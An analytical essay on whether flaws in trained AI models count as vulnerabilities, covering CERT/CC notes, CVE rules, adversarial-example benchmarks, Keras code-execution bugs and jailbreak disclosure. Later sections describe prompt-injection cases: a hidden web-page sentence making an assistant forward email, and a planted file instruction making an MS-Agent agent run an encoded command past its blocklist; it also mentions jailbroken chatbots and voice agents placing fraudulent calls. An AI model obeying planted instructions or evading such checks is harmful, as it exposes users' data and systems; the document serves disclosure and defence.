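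Because there is no fix, there is also no clear point at which the note is complete. Readers of the Tarn note could move to version 3.3, but no version number separates safe neural networks from unsafe ones. CERT/CC last updated VU#425163 on 4 June 2020, at revision 25, and the page still describes the state of defences at that time.

### Whether a classifier can "always" be fooled

CERT/CC wrote in its plain-language summary that this kind of algorithm "can always be fooled or manipulated if the adversary can interact with it". The evidence supports only part of this very strong claim.

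The formal version allows the difference between $x$ and $x'$ to be smaller than "some arbitrary" $\varepsilon$. If that means any $\varepsilon$, however tiny, the statement is false. Even the worst possible change of less than 0.051 per pixel can't flip the label of the 3 in the worked example. A similar argument applies to neural networks. Suppose changing every pixel by at most $d$ can never move any of the network's scores by more than $K \times d$. If the winning label leads by a margin $m$, no other label can overtake it until $2Kd$ reaches $m$. With a lead of 3 and a $K$ of 50, the label is safe against any change below 0.03 per pixel.

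In practice $K$ is usually so large that the guaranteed distance is too small to be useful, unless developers train the network to keep $K$ small. By 2020 researchers had obtained useful guarantees for some networks and small input changes, usually with a loss of accuracy. CERT/CC did not mention this work. Its statement is more defensible if $\varepsilon$ means a change small enough for people to overlook and the claim is that every practical classifier fails on some inputs.

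Measurements support that weaker claim. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defended image classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the leaderboard's 186 entries with ordinary classifiers. The table shows the most robust model on each of three image collections. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet contains larger ones in 1,000. The limits on the attacker's changes are in steps of brightness out of 255, for each colour in each pixel.

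| Images | Limit on change | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model, without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 steps | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 steps | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

On ImageNet, the attack makes the best model mislabel about 17 more pictures in every 100, besides the 21 it already gets wrong. The tested attacks fail on most pictures, so "always" is too strong for a single picture and a small change. But no model on the leaderboard is immune, and an attacker who can try many pictures, as a spammer can try many messages, needs only one that works.

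Accuracy under attack is also an upper limit, because a better attack might succeed where these four failed. According to *Auto-ART*, the developers of AutoAttack retested more than 50 defended models and found that published figures were often more than ten percentage points too high. Protection against one type of change may also do little against another. The same review describes a test of 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, in which accuracy fell below random guessing once the attacker could choose the worst combination. This result comes closer to justifying CERT/CC's "always", since real attackers can wear glasses or put down stickers and don't have to keep their changes within eight steps of brightness.

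The defence that CERT/CC recommended also makes models less accurate on normal pictures, which the note does not mention. Bunzel found that defended models were less accurate on these pictures than ordinary models of the same or a similar design, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. For a company whose customers rarely face attacks, this loss could outweigh the benefit. The loss has been shrinking, though. On ImageNet, defended models from 2019 averaged 62.6% accuracy without an attack, and those from 2024 averaged 77.4%. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these figures may miss more recent progress.

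Another reason for caution about "always" is that laboratory attacks often fail outside the laboratory. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes attacks on machine learning as brittle and prone to failure. A pattern painted on a missile launcher might hide it from a recognition system in most frames of a video, but one frame from a bad angle could reveal it. This is a fair objection to the car example, which worked on a closed course, but it applies much less to attacks on files, where the attacker controls every byte and can check the result before sending the file.

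### Reception and later notes

In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attack techniques for security analysts. Microsoft's announcement, *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), cited CERT/CC's advisory as "the first vuln note" to draw attention to arbitrary misclassification, and as one sign that attacks on machine learning were increasing. The advisory did not show an increase, since it documented a weakness and did not count attacks. The SEI, which runs CERT/CC, had also contributed to the matrix, so Microsoft's citation was not an entirely independent endorsement of the advisory.

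Microsoft had surveyed 28 businesses, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. It found that security analysts in particular tended to regard the risk as futuristic. Because these analysts read vulnerability notes, they could learn something that most machine-learning researchers already knew, even from an advisory with no patch.

Two years after the note, Lohn and Hoffman recommended a similar approach. They argued that machine-learning disclosures should emphasise mitigations over patches and inform a system's users as well as its vendor. They thanked a Jonathan Spring, presumably the note's co-author, for his feedback. They also thought users would need demonstration attacks to find out how vulnerable their own systems were. VU#425163 links to libraries that can generate such attacks but contains none itself.

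CERT/CC does not seem to have published another class-wide note on machine learning. In its lists for September 2023 to July 2024, January to July 2025, October to December 2025, and August and September 2026, all but one of the AI-related notes have titles that refer to particular products or services, such as ChatGPT-4o, the data-analysis tool PandasAI and Hugging Face's Transformers library. These months cover less than half of the period since 2020, so one could have appeared in the other months.

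Two CERT/CC notes from 2025 come close to the 2020 note in scope. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* refers to a systemic weakness in many popular AI systems, but it covers a set of existing services. *Lack of Sufficient Guardrails Lead to Excessive Agency*, whose full title ends "in Some LLM Applications", covers voice agents from one company, Retell AI.

CERT/CC also publishes broad notes about other technologies. In 2024 it published one about RADIUS, a protocol for controlling access to networks, and another about processors that use speculative execution, a technique for running instructions before the processor knows it will need them. Someone can amend a protocol's specification, and relatively few companies design processors, but nobody maintains gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks.

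Since then, CVE records have occasionally covered adversarial inputs in individual products. The Common Weakness Enumeration has a category for recognition systems that fail to handle such inputs. GCVE's *Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism*, a page in a European vulnerability database, lists only six CVE records that cite this category. The most recent, from April 2025, concerns Windows Hello, Microsoft's system for signing in with a face or fingerprint. Unlike VU#425163, this flaw has a vendor that can issue an update.

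## Whether a flaw in a trained model counts as a vulnerability

When a report about a model reaches CERT/CC, an analyst has to decide whether it describes a vulnerability. The decision matters because many security teams act only on flaws that have a CVE ID. Spring and colleagues noted in 2020 that when US government rules tell agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean "in the National Vulnerability Database", which accepts only flaws with a CVE ID.

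CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as any conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. The definition doesn't mention code, so a trained model could easily fall within it. It is harder to work out what a model's security policy is, especially if nobody has written one down. Analysts at the SEI have worked on this since 2020, and their answers differ from those of the chip company NVIDIA and some AI researchers.

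### A thought experiment about CVE IDs

In 2020 four SEI researchers, Spring, Galyardt, Householder and VanHoudnos, asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE IDs. They left out programming errors in machine-learning software, such as a memory error in the TensorFlow library, because those already receive IDs.

Security teams label vulnerabilities at several levels of generality. An instance is one vulnerable installation, such as the copy of Tarn's image library on a hospital's server. A CVE ID usually refers to a product, such as version 3.2 of that library. A category, such as "buffer overflow", is a type of mistake that many products share, and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists these. In slides from April 2021, Spring and colleagues pointed out that CVE IDs are not assigned to instances, categories or configuration errors. This raised the question of whether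 a machine-learning flaw is more like a faulty product or a type of mistake.

"On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems" considers assigning CVE IDs to flaws in algorithms and in model objects. An algorithm is the mathematical procedure that produces a model. The paper's example is gradient descent, the subject of VU#425163, CERT/CC's 2020 note on fooling classifiers. A model object is a particular set of trained weights that a developer saves, numbers and distributes.

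Spring and colleagues' example of a flawed model object involved a T-shirt pattern, designed by other researchers, that stopped two object detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLO v2, from recognising the wearer as a person. Both detectors were trained on COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs. Spring and colleagues called the imaginary entry for this flaw "CVE-tee".

### Algorithms and models at each stage

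The paper follows the two kinds of flaw through six services that a response team provides: discovery, intake, analysis, coordination, disclosure and response.

If flaws in trained models counted as vulnerabilities, the way they are discovered would change least. Academics who publish attacks on models would become vulnerability researchers, and they had written more than 1,900 papers since 2014. Deciding how many CVE IDs to issue is harder. Under the CVE rules, flaws that can be fixed independently get separate IDs. Two web browsers with the same kind of memory error get one each, and so would two algorithms with the same kind of flaw. But everything built with one algorithm would share its ID, because any real fix would have to be made to the algorithm.

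Models are easier to tell apart, but there are many more of them. At the time, attackers could fool any model whose defenses they knew, so every new model would have an open CVE ID from the day of its release. Spring and colleagues thought this might usefully warn anyone planning to rely on a model for security.

Intake analysts would need to learn how machine learning works. The paper suggested a dedicated response team for open-source machine learning, like those that already existed for industrial control systems. The SEI set up AISIRT three years later, although it focuses on AI systems that defence and national security organisations use.

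A specialist team would not make it easier to set priorities. Because CVSS assumes a reasonable worst case, the researchers expected most model flaws to score above 9 out of 10, close to the 10.0 they gave VU#425163. If nearly every flaw is rated critical, the scores don't help anyone choose what to fix first. The researchers blamed CVSS for this and thought that SSVC, CERT/CC's decision-tree method, would be easier to adapt.

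Their workload estimates are hard to reconcile. They expected model objects to need several orders of magnitude more IDs than algorithms, but no more than several hundred a year, compared with the 20,000 that the CVE system issued in 2019. Several hundred a year is plausible only if one ID covers many near-copies of a model, or if most models never get one.

Analysis means finding the cause and a countermeasure. Nobody could name the root cause of either kind of flaw, and organisations often don't know which algorithms their products contain. Vendors might also refuse to disclose the choice of algorithm as a trade secret. Analysts can do more with a specific model. To protect a building against the printed T-shirt that fools cameras, someone could require staff to wear uniforms or switch to infrared cameras, because a heat pattern that fools those is much harder to make than a printed shirt.

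Spring and colleagues expected the knowledge gap between the two communities to cause the most trouble during coordination. The academics who found the flaw would wonder why it needed an identifier after so many years. Coordinators would not know whom to notify about either kind of flaw, as CERT/CC had already found with VU#425163. If a particular model received an ID, the researcher who released it might see the ID as a black mark and stop sharing models, especially if nobody could say what to change.

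The paper still suggested that the two communities could learn to work together, as response teams and medical device makers had done over several years with some help from regulators. It also described OpenAI's release of its GPT-2 language model in stages over six months as an attempt at coordinated disclosure.

Disclosing machine-learning flaws would bring open conflict over when to publish. Security researchers usually warn the vendor before they publish, while academics who attacked models usually published without warning. The paper describes a conflict as almost certain but does not predict how it would end. The conflict would arise whether the flaw was in an algorithm or a model, since academics are under the same pressure to publish quickly in both cases.

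The response stage is the closest to failing completely. Security teams find vulnerable machines with scanners that look up product versions, but these usually can't detect which algorithm or model a commercial product contains. Flaws might therefore have IDs that no one matches to a system in use. Lohn and Hoffman described a similar difficulty two years later. Defenders can often detect a flaw in ordinary software without exploiting it, but this seems less true of machine learning, where systems are more often tailored to their users.

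Even an owner who knew that a system was vulnerable would have no patch to install. They could only add protections around the model, accept the risk or stop using it. A model-level ID has an advantage here too, because it can come with specific advice, such as using the infrared cameras.

### The 2020 rules and the analysts' doubts

Spring and colleagues then checked whether CERT/CC could have given VU#425163 a CVE ID under the rules of the time. Those rules had no strict definition of a vulnerability and left most decisions to the CNAs that issue the IDs. They did contain three tests:

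1. If a product's owner considers an issue a vulnerability, the CNA must treat it as one.
2. If the CNA finds that the issue violates the product's security policy, it should do so.
3. If a report describes a new vulnerability with a negative impact, the CNA may do so.

The first test hardly applies to gradient descent, which has no owner and no one to maintain a specification for it. MD5, an algorithm that computes short fingerprints of files, has a CVE ID, but a standards body maintains its specification.

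For the second test, the researchers suggested treating an acceptable error rate as a security policy. If a company accepts that its malware detector will miss one malicious file in a thousand, an attacker who can reliably produce files it misses has violated that policy, even though the detector's average performance is unchanged. This is a sensible policy for a system that everyone expects to make mistakes, but few owners write down an error rate as a security requirement, and the researchers warn that analysts find such policies difficult to reason about.

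The researchers found the third test somewhat harder. They thought an attack might not damage security in some systems that use gradient descent but probably would in others. Their strongest case therefore rested on the second and third tests and the CNA's discretion.

The rules also determined how many IDs to issue for a flawed specification. If programmers could implement it securely, each insecure product got its own ID. Otherwise, one ID covered them all. Floating-point arithmetic, the usual way for computers to handle decimals, has well-known errors, but a careful programmer can allow for them, so failing to do so is a flaw in the individual program. Nobody knew a secure way to train a model with gradient descent, so the rules pointed to a single ID for the whole method.

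Under a literal reading of the rules, VU#425163 qualified for a CVE ID. Several of the paper's authors and CERT/CC's analysts disagreed. They were uneasy that the flaw had no owner and that attackers cannot reach many models. They also worried about organisations whose policies require them to fix every flaw with a CVE ID promptly, because this one has no fix. They preferred to call it a weakness, meaning a category of mistake. The paper leaves open whether the rules or the analysts' intuitions should change.

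A suitable category, CWE-1039, already existed for recognition systems that mishandle adversarial inputs. In 2020 it was the only CWE entry about attacks on machine learning. Researchers at Microsoft and Harvard had listed 11 kinds of deliberate attack, and CWE-1039 matched one, so Spring and colleagues saw a need for at least ten more categories.

A category helps developers learn which mistakes to avoid, but it is less useful to the owner of a particular system because it does not identify any affected product.

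### AISIRT's answer

AISIRT was much less hesitant. At the RSA Conference in 2024, its leader Lauren McIlvenny and her SEI colleague Gregory Touhill presented lessons from its first six months or so, the first of which was "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024), McIlvenny said the team counts traditional software vulnerabilities, adversarial machine-learning weaknesses, and flaws that lead to combined cyber and AI attacks as vulnerabilities. These include the kind of flaw that several analysts had wanted to call a weakness in 2020.

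The slogan makes most sense as a claim about who should handle these flaws and how. CERT/CC's experience gives this claim some support. A study in 2014 and 2015 identified challenges in handling vulnerabilities in internet-connected devices, and the centre later recognised that many of the same challenges apply to AI systems. McIlvenny told Carnegie Mellon University in 2026 that industrial control systems and cloud computing went through a similar merger with the security field. She also wants AI researchers to learn from that field and change its procedures where necessary.

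The slogan is less useful as a definition. Six months is a short time, and a team that works on defence systems probably sees many attacks and few complaints about problems such as a chatbot's political bias. AISIRT also listed as a lesson that AI systems differ from traditional IT in several ways.

Householder and colleagues at the SEI published another set of lessons in August 2024, in a paper on coordinated disclosure for AI and machine-learning systems. Longpre and colleagues cite it as an extension of coordinated disclosure to AI, but they also note that, unlike conventional software, models have no distinct exploited and non-exploited states. A server is either running an intruder's commands or it isn't, but a chatbot's weights are the same before and after it gives a forbidden answer, so an investigator who examined only the model would find no trace of the attack.

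### The CVE Program's definition

The CVE Program has since adopted a definition. Its current rules, the *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), are version 4.2.0, which took effect on 25 August 2026. The program approved version 4.0 in May 2024, with effect from that August, and version 4.1.0 in May 2025.

VulDB, a commercial vulnerability database, quotes the definition behind the rule on what counts as a vulnerability. The definition's first part describes a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, with a negative impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability. These three traditional aims of security mean keeping information private, keeping data and systems free of unauthorised changes, and keeping them working. The second part is CERT/CC's definition, including the words "explicit or implicit security policy".

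The semicolon in the CVE rule leaves the relationship between its two halves unclear. If the second half restates the first, a flaw must harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. If it is an alternative, violating a security policy is enough. VulDB seems to take the narrower view, since its own definition requires a breach of one of those three properties and it considers this well in line with the CVE rule. The two readings rarely give different answers for ordinary software, but they might for a jailbreak.

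The assignment of CVE IDs is supposed to be technology neutral and apply to AI as it does to cloud services. Two members of the CVE programme's governing board discussed this in *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*, an episode of the programme's podcast, We Speak CVE. One of them, Art Manion, also co-wrote CERT/CC's disclosure guide, the source of the "explicit or implicit" definition.

The programme formed an AI working group to help interpret its neutral rule. According to CVE Board minutes from before the 2025 VulnCon security conference, the group was trying to clarify the programme's stance. Later minutes describe a draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI, which concentrates on prompt injection and on bugs in the code that loads saved models. The group emphasised that most issues arise in the applications of models rather than in the models themselves.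 Board members also asked for precise guidance on telling vulnerabilities apart from weaknesses and exploits, a distinction that had divided CERT/CC's analysts in 2020.

CNAs may be reluctant to take on a new class of reports. In the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (July 2026), participants said that their workloads had risen sharply and that separating real findings from noise took more effort. Nearly half of the participants worked on assigning or publishing CVE records.

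### NVIDIA's case against CVE IDs for models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, a post that was online by October 2025, makes the fullest case against model-level IDs. According to the company, most proposals for them describe one of three things:

- **Faults in surrounding software.** An application might handle user sessions carelessly, for example. The CVE ID belongs to that software.
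- **Supply-chain problems.** Someone may have tampered with the weights or the training data. NVIDIA would usually deal with this by checking where files come from.
- **Statistical behaviour.** Models memorise data, show bias and respond badly to adversarial inputs. NVIDIA does not consider these vulnerabilities and expects application designers to allow for them.

NVIDIA asks two questions about any proposed ID: whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model for an ID to help users find and fix it. It thinks the answer to both is almost always no. Its one exception is models that an attacker has poisoned during training so that they misbehave when given a hidden trigger, because the poisoned file is a distinct object that people can identify and remove.

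The second question is the stronger part of the argument. An ID for the mere fact that a classifier can be fooled gives users nothing to act on, because the alternatives can be fooled too. CERT/CC's analysts had much the same worry in 2020. But for some model flaws, an ID would give users something to act on. If a jailbreak works on one version of a chatbot and the developer trains the next version to resist it, companies still using the old version could learn from an ID that they should upgrade.

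NVIDIA's answer to the first question makes that question less convincing. The company argues that a model under attack still performs inference as designed, applying its weights to the input as usual. Tarn's image library also followed its code exactly when it wrote past the end of its memory. The fault was that the code did something Tarn never wanted. Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, so a chatbot that complies with one has failed in a similar sense.

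NVIDIA compares attacks on models to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into, for example, a website's search box. The database works correctly, and the fault is in the website for passing the commands on. The comparison fits many AI products that give a model too much power. But a website's programmer can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. A language model receives its instructions and the untrusted text as one sequence of words, and application developers have no equally reliable way to make it treat some of those words only as data.

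The company also relies on a narrow account of the CVE rules. It describes a vulnerability as a weakness that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability, but omits the half of the definition about security policies.

A CVE ID for an application can lead to a fix in a model. CVE-2019-8760 concerned Face ID, Apple's system for unlocking devices by face, and Spring and colleagues noted that Apple had fixed it by "improving Face ID machine learning models". NVIDIA could accept this case because the ID refers to Apple's product. NVIDIA's position is harder to apply when a developer publishes a model as a file of weights without an application. Spring and colleagues thought such a file was fairly clearly a product that could have an ID, since it has a version and can stay in use for years. In NVIDIA's view, the ID would have to go to each company that built something with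 the file, and many of those companies may not know about the flaw.

Both sides can agree about some attacks on models, such as the one in FLARE-AI's sample report, which stole part of two OpenAI models. NVIDIA blames such thefts on services that allow unrestricted queries or return too much detail. On that view, the weakness was in OpenAI's API, and OpenAI could fix it there.

### Proposals to report every flaw

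Another group wants to stop asking whether a flaw is a vulnerability. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (October 2024), Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed a disclosure process for all flaws in machine-learning models, whether or not they concern security. An earlier version, *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, appeared that February with the subtitle "Beyond Security Vulnerabilities".

The proposed process would rely on expanded model cards, the documents in which developers describe what a model is for and how well it works. An independent panel would settle disputes, and automated checks would help to verify reports. CERT/CC's definition leaves the analyst to judge what a model should do. Under this process the developer would have to state it, so a reporter could compare the model's behaviour with the statement. However, a developer could write a vague statement that gives reporters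 little to work with, and the panel would presumably have to deal with such cases.

In AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, Cattell described the proposal as the minimum changes needed to reuse the CVE process for machine learning, and admitted that it was mostly untested. AI Village, to which he belongs, was trying out parts of it at its second Generative Red Team, an event where participants look for flaws in a model.

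Experience with separate identifiers is not very encouraging. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance runs the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which gives its own IDs to AI flaws and covers poor performance as well as security. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted 40 public vulnerability entries in the database, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023, and found that it concentrates on flaws from the development stage and does not yet cover models in use. An identifier is valuable mainly because scanners, vendors and regulators already use it, and a new system starts without those users.

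In July 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a Stanford programme held an expert workshop to compare AI flaws with ordinary ones, and participants reached a middle position on how much the two have in common. The workshop's full report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), warns that without established norms for disclosure, organisations may prefer not to learn about vulnerabilities in their AI systems. Definitions can add to this reluctance, which the CVE debate tends to overlook. If calling a flaw a "vulnerability" creates a duty to fix it when nobody can, a company has a reason not to look for such flaws.

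The report also found little sign of real attacks. As of September 2022, only one of the case studies collected by MITRE, which also administers the CVE list, resembled a real-world attack of a kind that researchers had studied, and that was the manipulation of Microsoft's chatbot Tay. The AI Incident Database contained one more clear case. These figures are now old, and by 2024 Touhill was describing a lot of real-world activity against AI systems, although he included attacks on the software and hardware around models.

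### Three test cases

The definitions are easier to judge when applied to particular flaws. In the first case, a recruitment tool ranks women's applications below identical ones from men. In the second, a passage of odd-looking text makes a chatbot explain how to forge a prescription. In the third, a hidden sentence on a web page causes an assistant summarising the page to forward the user's email to a stranger.

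| Case | Policy violated | Is it written down? | Harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability | Does "implicit security policy" settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased ranking | Equal treatment of applicants | Often | None in the usual sense | Mostly, as not a vulnerability |
| Jailbreak | The chatbot must refuse some requests | Usually | Disputed | No |
| Leaked email | Strangers must not read the user's mail | Rarely | Clear loss of confidentiality | Yes, as a vulnerability |

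A recruitment tool that ranks candidates in a biased way probably breaks the employer's rules, and in many places the law. CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of an "explicit or implicit security policy". This definition doesn't require an attacker, so only the word "security" excludes the case. Spring and colleagues set fairness aside for this reason, because they thought people generally regard a model's fidelity to a policy like equal treatment as a question of quality. The word "implicit" does not change this, since an unstated expectation that a recruitment tool will be fair is still not about security. Cattell and colleagues would accept the report, because their process covers flaws of any kind.

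Whether a biased model counts as a vulnerability can depend on where people use it, so an analyst can't classify it without knowing the setting. Suppose an office uses facial recognition to unlock its entrance, and the model mistakes strangers for employees more often in one ethnic group than in others. The bias lets some strangers through a locked door, which violates an implicit security policy. Householder once made a similar point about buildings, which had no aeroplane-related vulnerabilities before the invention of the aeroplane.

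In the jailbreak case, the developer's usage policy probably forbids help with forgery, so the policy is explicit. The dispute is over whether it is a security policy. One argument that it is a security policy is that the developer made the rule to keep people with bad intentions from getting help, and the attacker has defeated a control meant to enforce it. On the other side, the chatbot has revealed no private data and still works normally, and the person typing is allowed to use it. The same definition would have to cover a rule against explaining how to make a weapon and a rule against swearing. Most people would call only the first a security matter, but the definition gives no criterion for separating them.

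CERT/CC has in effect treated some jailbreaks as vulnerabilities, since it published a vulnerability note in 2025 about two that worked on several chatbots. Many vendors do not count flaws in trained models as vulnerabilities. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, which examined 264 vendors, found that policies seldom accept reports of jailbreaks (27%) or hallucinations (17%), and accept reports of harmful outputs somewhat more often (45%). About 39% of vendors either dismissed AI-related reports or had no way to receive any, and another 44% had policies that did not mention AI.

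In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave and colleagues describe companies that accept jailbreak reports but dispute their severity. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for weapons-related outputs and grade submissions against criteria that reporters can't see. Because part of the policy is secret, reporters have no way to argue that an output violated it.

If a vulnerability is a violation of the developer's policy, developers also have an incentive to promise less. A company could release a model that answers every question about forgery, state no restrictions, and never receive a valid jailbreak report. An implicit policy could close this gap, but then a coordinator such as CERT/CC would have to decide what a model ought to refuse, which is a much larger judgement than deciding whether strangers should be able to run commands on a hospital's computer.

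The leaked email broke an implicit rule, since the assistant's maker clearly did not want web pages to send the user's email to strangers, even if it never wrote that down. The leak also meets the narrower reading of the CVE definition, because it exposed private information. NVIDIA would agree that this is a vulnerability, but would place it in the assistant, which let a model send email without a check.

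It is still unclear how many vulnerabilities to count. Any assistant built on the same model could have the same problem if it reads web pages and can send messages. The old CVE rule about secure implementations offers a way to decide. If the maker can solve the problem, for instance by asking the user to approve every outgoing message, then a secure implementation exists and each product without such a safeguard should get its own ID. If users approve messages without reading them, that safeguard is weaker than it looks, and the case for a single entry covering the model is stronger.

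## Software bugs in AI infrastructure and flaws in model behaviour

Most of the AI-related notes that CERT/CC published between 2024 and 2026 concern ordinary bugs in the programs and chips that load, serve or run models, so they don't depend on whether a trained model can itself have a vulnerability. To sort a report about an AI product, an analyst can imagine replacing the model with a dummy that prints whatever text the attacker likes. If the attack still works, at least part of the flaw is in the surrounding software, which its maker can repair. If there is nothing left to attack, the flaw is in the model's behaviour.

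One way to distinguish a software bug from a flaw in model behaviour is to replace the model with a dummy that returns preset output and check whether the problem remains. A memory leak in a graphics chip remains, while a jailbreak disappears because the dummy has no rules to bypass. An assistant that forwards the user's email because a web page contains instructions to do so is harder to classify. The assistant would also forward the email if the dummy's output included that command, so its software has a flaw of its own, but a real attacker can exploit that flaw only by deceiving a real model.

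### Graphics chips and model files

CERT/CC's *GPU kernel implementations susceptible to memory leak*, published on 16 January 2024, covers a flaw in some graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic for AI models. These GPUs did not clear their local memory, a small, fast working area, when a program finished, so another program could read what was left. Researchers at the security firm Trail of Bits found the flaw and named it LeftoverLocals. Their report, *LeftoverLocals* (2024), describes how an attacker could use the leftover data to eavesdrop on a language model's answers.

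The coordination was slow but otherwise conventional. According to SC Media, disclosure through CERT/CC began on 11 September 2023, 127 days before publication. That is nearly three times the default embargo. The researchers found affected chips from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination Technologies. At least one Intel chip passed the test, but Intel never replied. Apple had fixed its A17 and M3 processors, and AMD promised mitigations from March 2024. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a new operating mode that stops programs from running side by side on the GPU and clears its registers between them.

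On unpatched chips, the alternative was for every programmer whose code uses local memory to overwrite it with zeros before the code finishes. But a compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chip, may delete that step because nothing later in the program uses the zeros. Trail of Bits noted that few tools exist for checking whether this has happened.

CERT/CC used a single identifier, CVE-2023-4969, for a flaw in chips from several companies, even though each company had to fix its own. Deciding how many identifiers to use therefore takes judgement for ordinary bugs too.

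The Keras case looks even more routine, but it led to a dispute with the vendor. Keras is a widely used library for building neural networks. CERT/CC's *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024) describes a feature that lets developers put their own Python code inside a model. Saving the model writes that code to the file, and older versions of Keras run it when someone loads the file, with all the permissions of the loading program. An attacker could add hidden code to a popular model and share the altered copy.

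CERT/CC notified Google on 10 January 2024 and published the note (CVE-2024-3660) 97 days later, on 16 April. The remedy was to upgrade to Keras 2.13 or later, which by default refuses to load such code. Google did not consider this a vulnerability. The security documentation for TensorFlow, the Google software on which Keras runs, already warned that an untrusted model is equivalent to an untrusted program. CERT/CC listed Google as Not Affected, but explained in an addendum that it was publishing the note with a CVE ID so that users would know to upgrade.

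CERT/CC's reasoning relied on the word "implicit" in its definition of a vulnerability. Google's explicit policy was that loading a model means running it, but many people who download models from sites such as Hugging Face assume that a model only computes predictions. CERT/CC asked the makers of AI software to bring their written policies and code into line with that assumption. The same argument is difficult to settle for jailbreaks. It was easier here because few people would dispute that a downloaded model should not take over their computer, and because CERT/CC could recommend a newer version.

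The fix in version 2.13 checks only files in the newest Keras format, so code in a model saved in an older format can still get past it. In 2026 Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12481* described another way round the safeguard that works when a program has not explicitly switched on safe mode. Red Hat advises people to load models only from trusted sources, as CERT/CC did two years earlier.

Similar flaws appeared in other products. Many Python programs store objects in a format called pickle, which can hold code as well as data. In its Keras note, CERT/CC described pickle's weaknesses as well documented. It later listed pickle flaws in SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, and in MLflow, which helps teams manage models. Another SGLang flaw let an attacker hide code in a model file's chat template, which formats a conversation as text for the model. These are old programming mistakes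 that an analyst can recognise without special knowledge of machine learning.

### The same process with a behaviour flaw

In November 2025 CERT/CC published a note on Retell AI, whose service lets customers set up telephone agents with human-sounding voices. The agents run on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 models. According to CERT/CC, the service had too few guardrails (filters on a model's inputs and outputs), so someone with little technical skill could use it to make large numbers of fraudulent calls.

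| | Keras Lambda layers | Retell AI's voice agents |
|---|---|---|
| Affected version | Before 2.13 | None given |
| Repeatability | Older versions run the code whenever someone loads the file | No success rate given |
| Fix | Upgrade, and use the newest file format | Advice to add guardrails and human approval |
| Identifier | CVE-2024-3660 | CERT/CC's own number only |
| Severity score from CERT/CC | None | None |

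The missing version makes it harder to tell whether the Retell note is still accurate, because Retell may have added guardrails after publication. It matters less to Retell's customers than it would to users of Keras, since customers of an online service usually can't choose which version they use. The titles of CERT/CC's two 2025 jailbreak notes are hardly more precise. One refers to "ChatGPT-4o", the target of a jailbreak called Time Bandit, and the other to "various GPT services".

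Anyone can check the Keras flaw by loading one file, but a language model's answers vary. The Retell note doesn't give the prompts, the number of attempts or the share of calls in which the agent went along with the fraud, so a reader can't tell how often the agents comply.

CERT/CC notified Retell on 29 August and four of its competitors, Bland AI, Lindy, Synthflow AI and Vapi AI, on 23 and 24 September. None sent a statement, and CERT/CC lists the status of all five as Unknown. OpenAI, which supplies the models, is not listed. If the fault is that the model can be instructed to deceive people on the telephone, OpenAI was at least as able as Retell to correct it.

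The note's title calls the problem "excessive agency", a term from a list of common risks that the non-profit security organisation OWASP publishes. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* applies the term to systems whose functions, permissions or independence are so broad that an unexpected or manipulated output can do damage. Retell's agents fit this only loosely, because in the main scenario the agent follows its operator's instructions and the operator is the fraudster. The victims are people who answer the telephone and never chose to use the product. A conventional vulnerability note can do little for them, and CERT/CC could only suggest that they be careful and avoid giving sensitive information to an AI voice.

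### Prompt injection in an agent

An agent is a program that lets a model take actions, such as opening files, searching the web or running commands. A prompt injection does its damage through permissions that the user or developer gave the agent on purpose.

CERT/CC's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) shows how a software bug in an AI framework goes through the ordinary process. MS-Agent, from the Chinese model-sharing platform ModelScope, is a free framework for building agents. Its Shell tool passes commands to the operating system. Before a command runs, the function check_safe() compares it with a list of forbidden patterns.

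Suppose a programmer asks an agent built on MS-Agent to summarise a software project from the internet. One of the project's text files contains a sentence telling any AI system that reads it to run a certain command. The model may treat the sentence as part of the job and ask the Shell tool to run the command. If the command were written plainly, check_safe() might block it, but the attacker has encoded it or used an unusual spelling that the operating system understands, so it matches no pattern on check_safe()'s list. The command runs with the agent's privileges, and can copy the programmer's files to the attacker or install software that survives a restart.

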